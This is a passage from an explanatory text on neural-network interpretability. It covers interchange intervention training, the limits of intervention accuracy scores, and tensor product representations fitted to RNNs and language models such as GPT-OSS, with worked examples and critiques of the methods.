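If a network doesn't compute with the intended symbols, developers can train it to. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, fixes the algorithm and the alignment in advance. It performs the swaps during training, treats the algorithm's answer as the correct one, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(A_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

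DAS minimises much the same quantity, but it changes the rotation and leaves the network alone.

In the first "and" network, one training step on a single failing swap made all 32 swaps agree with the algorithm, and the four ordinary answers stayed correct. The step raised the $x_1$-to-$h_1$ weight from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the $x_2$-to-$h_2$ weight from 0.50 to about 0.55, and slightly changed the output weights and the bias.

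A larger experiment used a grid of four handwritten digits, and the network had to name the digit that the top-left one points to. A top-left digit of 0 to 3 points to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The target algorithm has a variable for each digit and gets their values from the dataset's labels. On this and two language tasks, networks trained with interchange interventions generalised better and matched the target algorithm more closely than networks trained with the alternatives tested. One alternative was to train the hidden states to predict the algorithm's variables, which makes a concept easy to decode but doesn't make the network use it.

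The same weakness affects the Semantic Loss, which can leave a network with a correct "red light" output that its decision ignores. Interchange intervention training penalises this, because swapping "red light" would then have no effect. If its loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. But with camera images, developers can train on only a tiny share of the pairs, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the others. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that the result can also depend on the alignment developers start from.

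A high IIA after this training shows that developers succeeded in putting the structure into the network. It isn't evidence that networks acquire symbols by themselves. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies the algorithm even in the analysis of ordinary networks.

### How far a score reaches

Suppose a driving network trained in the ordinary way has a hidden state that matches "pedestrian" with an IIA of 100% on new images, far above what a random rotation achieves. This is good evidence of causal use, which no probe or label test can provide. The decision depends on that state in the way the rule prescribes, at least for the tested images and under the chosen alignment.

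Passing a swap test is also some evidence of grounding, since a state that confused pedestrians with red lights would fail. But swaps can't distinguish meanings that apply to the same test images, such as "pedestrian" and "upright moving shape", so the images must be chosen as carefully as those for a label test.

The score also does not identify a single algorithm. Wu and colleagues accept that even when IIA is 100%, other abstractions may also be correct. For example, "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" always has the same value as "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", and a network could in principle contain the intermediate results of both. Researchers can rule out the alternatives they think of and check whether a variable splits into simpler ones, as BERT's entailment variable did. A swap can also create a state that no input produces. In the first "and" network, no input gives $h_1$ = 0.45 together with $h_2$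 = 0.50. The network's answer after such a swap may not reflect how it handles real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem.

A low score is harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic, in two versions of a language network. On new problems, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. The scores were similarly low on the problems used to choose the intervention, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search did not find a good alignment even there. The networks may not use a carried digit, or they may store it in a non-linear form that no rotation can isolate, or spread it over several layers or positions when the search swaps only one.

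## Can a symbolic formula stand in for the network's representations?

An interchange intervention takes its replacement activations from another run of the same network, but researchers can also calculate them from symbols. For example, a formula could take the words "cats", "chase" and "dogs" and their positions in the sentence, and produce a list of numbers as long as the network's own list of activations. If the network behaves as usual when the formula's numbers replace those activations, the formula supplies everything the network needed from them.

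A weaker kind of substitute is a set of rules that matches a network's outputs and leaves its internal states alone.

### Rules that match the outputs

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, extract rules of this sort. They divide an input into about ten parts, such as ten words of a prompt, and run the network with every combination of parts masked, 1,024 combinations in all. They then write the network's output as a sum of weighted terms. An AND term counts if every part in a certain group is visible, and an OR term counts if at least one is. The 100 terms with the largest weights matched the outputs with an R² of 0.997. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, so 1 is a perfect match.)

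The main finding is how few terms are enough to match a network. Depending on the network, an average of 10 to 79 terms per input had noticeable weights. A match alone is guaranteed, because there are 2,048 possible terms and only 1,024 outputs, so some set of terms will match each network.

Such rules are weak evidence about internal states, because two networks with the same outputs get the same rules. The rule "true if both inputs are true" perfectly matches the outputs of the first small "and" network, although that network failed some swaps of its hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the terms to the whole network and not to particular neurons, so there is no state to replace or edit. A formula for the internal states is a more specific claim, and it can be wrong even when every output rule is right.

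### Binding words to positions

The simplest way to turn several symbols into one list of numbers is to give each symbol its own list, or vector, and add the vectors. Let "cats" be (2, 1), "chase" (0, 1) and "dogs" (1, 3). The totals for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are both (3, 5), because the order of addition makes no difference.

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations (1990) avoid this problem. They treat a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. Here, the fillers are the words and the roles are their positions in the sentence. Fillers and roles both have vectors. Binding a filler to its role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table called their tensor product. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole sentence.

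Let the subject role be (1, 1, 0), the verb role (0, 1, 0) and the object role (0, 1, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&3&1\\1&5&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and "dogs chase cats" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\3&3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2&2\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\3&5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

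The middle column is still (3, 5) in both cases, but the outer columns differ.

We can also recover each word. To find the verb, we need a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the verb role and 0 when multiplied by the other two, and (−1, 1, −1) does this. Applied to the first sentence, it gives −2 + 3 − 1 = 0 for the top row and −1 + 5 − 3 = 1 for the bottom row. The result, (0, 1), is the vector for "chase". This works exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

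A trained network is unlikely to arrange its activations this neatly, and the size of the table may not match the size of the layer. The version that researchers fit to networks therefore adds one more step:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors of filler $i$ and its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The weights $W$ mix the entries of the table into as many numbers as the layer has activations, and $b$ adds a constant to each.

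### Fitting the formula and putting it back

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced a way to test whether a network's vectors have this form in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. In August 2026, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by some of the same researchers, extended the method, now named DISCOVER, to large language models. Their running example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its encoder compresses a list such as Q M Z into 64 numbers, and its decoder writes Z M Q from them. Ten copies of the network all reversed new lists perfectly.

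The researchers choose a set of fillers and roles, here letters and positions. Keeping the network fixed, they adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the formula's 64 numbers are as close as possible to the encoder's on 50,000 lists. They then give the decoder the formula's numbers for 5,000 other lists, with no further training. The approximation accuracy is the share of these lists for which the decoder writes the whole reversed list correctly.

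The choice of roles is a hypothesis about how the network keeps track of position. The researchers tried five:

| Roles | Role of M in Q M Z C | Result for list reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | poor |
| Right-to-left | third from the end | almost as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | second, and third from the end | at least 99.98% in all ten copies |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | worse than bidirectional |
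| Bag of words | present | poor |

The poor results show that the decoder doesn't simply produce the right answer from any roughly suitable numbers. The number of roles doesn't explain the differences, since there are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 bidirectional ones. Bidirectional roles averaged over 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of four kinds of network and three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving lists), and 97.3% in the other. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, the bag of words also fitted reasonably well.

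DISCOVER can also fail. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found no roles that fitted a network that read digits in both directions, though the network itself was only 83% accurate on its task. For four networks that encode English sentences, a bag of words did almost as well as structured roles on most tasks.

A formula may fail only because the researchers guessed the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, studied a network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. The formula scored no higher than 44% with any of their hand-made role schemes. When they trained a second network to assign the roles, the score rose to 94.8%. Learned roles give the formula more freedom to fit, because a role vector computed from the surrounding words might carry information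 about those words. But when the researchers restricted each word to one of a fixed list of roles and fitted the formula again, it still scored 92.4%.

### Seven language networks

In a large language network, every word and punctuation mark has a vector at every layer, so there is no single vector for a sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* starts with the full stop's vector, because the full stop comes last and can therefore carry information about everything before it. The paper tests seven networks, which are versions of Gemma, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen, OLMo and Llama, at five layers each.

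To check that the full stop's vector encodes the sentence, the researchers trained a separate reader network to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. The reader was perfect on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually scored above 85% on lists of three to five nouns and above 50% on more complex sentences, where every word had to be right. When they gave the reader the formula's vectors instead, its accuracy remained perfect on the simple sentences and about the same on lists. On lists, 12 bidirectional roles did much better than 301 roles based on the preceding word.

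On complex sentences, the reader was more accurate with the formula than with the real vectors, so the formula isn't a faithful copy of them. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. The researchers conclude that the network realises the symbolic structure only approximately, and that the formula is a cleaner version of that structure. That may be right, since the reader learned to use the structure from the real vectors alone. But the formula starts from the correct words in their correct positions, so it can also restore information that the network had blurred or lost.

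These results also depend on a reader that the researchers trained themselves, so they don't show that the language networks use the structure.

### GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, code and language

In a second set of experiments, GPT-OSS, an open network from OpenAI, produced the answers itself. The six tasks were arithmetic such as 7 + −6 * 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence (making it passive, changing its tense and turning it into a question). The researchers left the vectors of the fixed instructions unchanged and replaced those of everything after them, at all 25 layers, with the output of one fitted formula per layer.

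The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter of list x". Each word's vector contained a pair for that word and a pair for every earlier word. With these roles, the average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's on all six tasks. GPT-OSS scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and over 96% on the rest. Roles that covered only the current word did worse, so the vectors apparently combine information about several words.

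The score counts correct answers rather than agreement with the network's answers. If GPT-OSS and its version with the formula each get 76% of the syllogisms right, they could still disagree on up to 48% of them. A formula that stands in for the network should also reproduce its mistakes, and comparing the answers problem by problem would test that. McCoy and colleagues did this for their sentence encoders in 2018.

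### Editing one part of a structure

Replacing whole vectors can succeed even if the network confuses the concepts that the formula names. In the mistaken driving extractor, the "red light" activation is 1 if a pedestrian, a red light or both are present, and the "pedestrian" activation is always 0. Suppose the car stops if either activation is above 0.5, and we fit a formula that starts from a constant and adds one amount for a real pedestrian and another for a real red light. If the four situations are equally common, the closest fit to the "red light" activation is 0.25 for an empty road, 0.75 for either one alone and 1.25 for both. The network makes the right decision in all four situations when these values replace its own.

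Editing the network's activation shows why the formula can't stand in for it. The activation is 1 both for a pedestrian alone and for a pedestrian with a red light. The formula assigns 0.5 to a pedestrian, so suppose we subtract 0.5 from each activation to remove the pedestrian. The car should then go in the first case and stop in the second. But both edits leave 0.5, so the decision is the same in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

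Soulos and colleagues introduced edits of this kind for tensor product representations. To move "clever" from the object to the subject in "The spy helped the clever poet", we compute

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}).$$

GPT-OSS should then respond as if the sentence were "The clever spy helped the poet". Later words also carry traces of "clever", so *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* applies the matching edit to every affected word at every layer. In a task where GPT-OSS had to change the tense of a sentence, moving an adjective worked 98% of the time, a relative clause 95.8% and a prepositional phrase 89.2%. (In the examples given for these figures, the phrase moves from object to subject. The paper also describes the opposite move, from "the clever doctor helped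 the lawyer" to "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".)

Changing a filler also worked. Turning the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 into an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials each, the average success rate was 90.3%. These edits are stronger evidence of causal use than the full replacements because they leave most of each vector as the network produced it.

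Edits also helped decide between two role schemes. Roles based on word order alone had fitted GPT-OSS almost as well as the task-specific roles, so the edits might have worked by moving words to new positions in a sequence. In an experiment on passives and tense, edits based on sentence structure had high accuracy, while edits based only on word order had low accuracy. When only the edited word's own vectors were changed, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less often, which suggests that information about structure is spread over many words.

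Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, compared such edits with ordinary swaps of activations between prompts that differed only in the subject. For the edits, they calculated the difference in activations from a fitted formula instead of running the second prompt. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.9998 across layers and positions in three language networks. The paper shares an author with the DISCOVER study, so this isn't an independent replication.

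### How much the fit could absorb

DAS could raise IIA above chance even in untrained networks if their hidden layers were large enough, so a good score can come partly from the freedom of the fit. The formula has such freedom in $W$ and the fitted vectors. The simple sentences use 80 nouns and 16 verbs, and each word has a vector of 100 numbers. The 96 word vectors can therefore be linearly independent, which lets $W$ assign any vector to each combination of word and role. The vectors for "poet as subject" and "poet as object" could then have nothing in common, and the formula would amount to a lookup table.

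Even a table is a real restriction, because sums of three of its 176 entries (80 + 16 + 80) have to account for all 102,400 possible sentences. Researchers can also test, without fitting anything, whether the network's vector is a sum of separate contributions from each pair. If it is, the vector for the list 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, should equal the vector for 2 5 7. Zhang and McCoy found that the intended list was the closest match 99.2% of the time in networks that copy or reverse digit sequences. Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations*, had found the same regularity in a network that answers queries about symbolic expressions, though only approximately and for expressions with two pairs.

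This evidence does not distinguish a lookup table from real binding, in which one vector for "poet" and one for "subject" combine by a general rule. A lookup table has no entry for a pair that was missing from the data used to build it, so the August 2026 study withheld certain pairs, such as C in third position, while fitting the formula and then tested it on lists that contained them. The networks themselves had been trained on these pairs.

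This test has a strict baseline, which assumes that a formula without binding could still place every letter that is in a familiar position. If three of the six letters in a list are in unfamiliar positions, the decoder would have to guess how to arrange those three in the remaining places. There are 3! = 6 arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. With two letters in unfamiliar positions, the baseline is one in two. With only one, it is 100% because a single place is left, so only lists with two or more such letters are informative.

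All the networks that handle letter lists, except the standard Transformer trained to interleave, did far better than this baseline. All seven language networks also did far better, as did GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. The researchers also built networks with known internal structure. The formula generalised to new pairs in those with systematic binding, but not in those without it. For these tests they added a penalty on the formula's parameters, presumably because an unrestricted fit can produce a table even when a general rule exists.

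This result concerns the vectors for combinations that the network already handles, so it doesn't show that the network can handle new ones. Earlier work found that networks trained on a word such as "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. The DISCOVER researchers suggest that training may arrange the vectors systematically only for pairs that occur in the training data.

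A good fit doesn't identify a unique formula either. A formula with bidirectional roles can match one with left-to-right roles by ignoring half of the role information, so its success doesn't show that the network encodes positions from both ends. Similarly, a good fit with the tensor product doesn't show that the network uses that method of binding, because other methods are special cases of the formula once $W$ is included. One example is holographic reduced representations, which compress each pair into a shorter vector. The evidence supports fillers bound to roles and added together, but not a particular way of binding them.

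### A description of the problem, not its solution

The formula can't represent most intermediate results. In the problem 2 + 8 * 7, it adds one contribution for the 8 and another for the 7. The contribution of the 8 would be the same if the 7 were a 3, because the roles depend on positions, signs and operators but not on the other digits. The sum therefore can't include a separate symbol for 56. GPT-OSS still answered almost as accurately with the formula's vectors as with its own, so it must be able to do the multiplication after the replaced text, when it starts to write the answer.

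GPT-OSS's own vectors may already contain the product, but the replacement test can't show this. It shows that a symbolic description of the problem is sufficient input for whatever calculation follows. Finding out whether the network computes 8 * 7 first and then adds 2 requires intervening on a variable for the product. The researchers state that they aim to explain the structure of the vectors, not how the network produces them or what later layers do with them.

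The formula also leaves out part of the vectors. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments on simple sentences, it explained over 90% of the variation in networks designed to produce sentence vectors and at least 60% in ordinary language networks. The unexplained variation may be noise, or it may matter for tasks that nobody tested. All the sentences, programs and sums came from fixed templates. The analysis of every layer covered only one language network, because it took over 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. It used the same roles at every layer, but this doesn't show that every layer stores the same information, because a formula can succeed even if it includes information that the network doesn't store.

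In these experiments the fillers are letters, digits and words that appear in the input, so the researchers know exactly which symbols are present. A driving network receives only pixels, so someone has to label the pedestrians in every image before fitting a formula with "pedestrian" as a filler, and those labels may match "upright moving shape" just as well.
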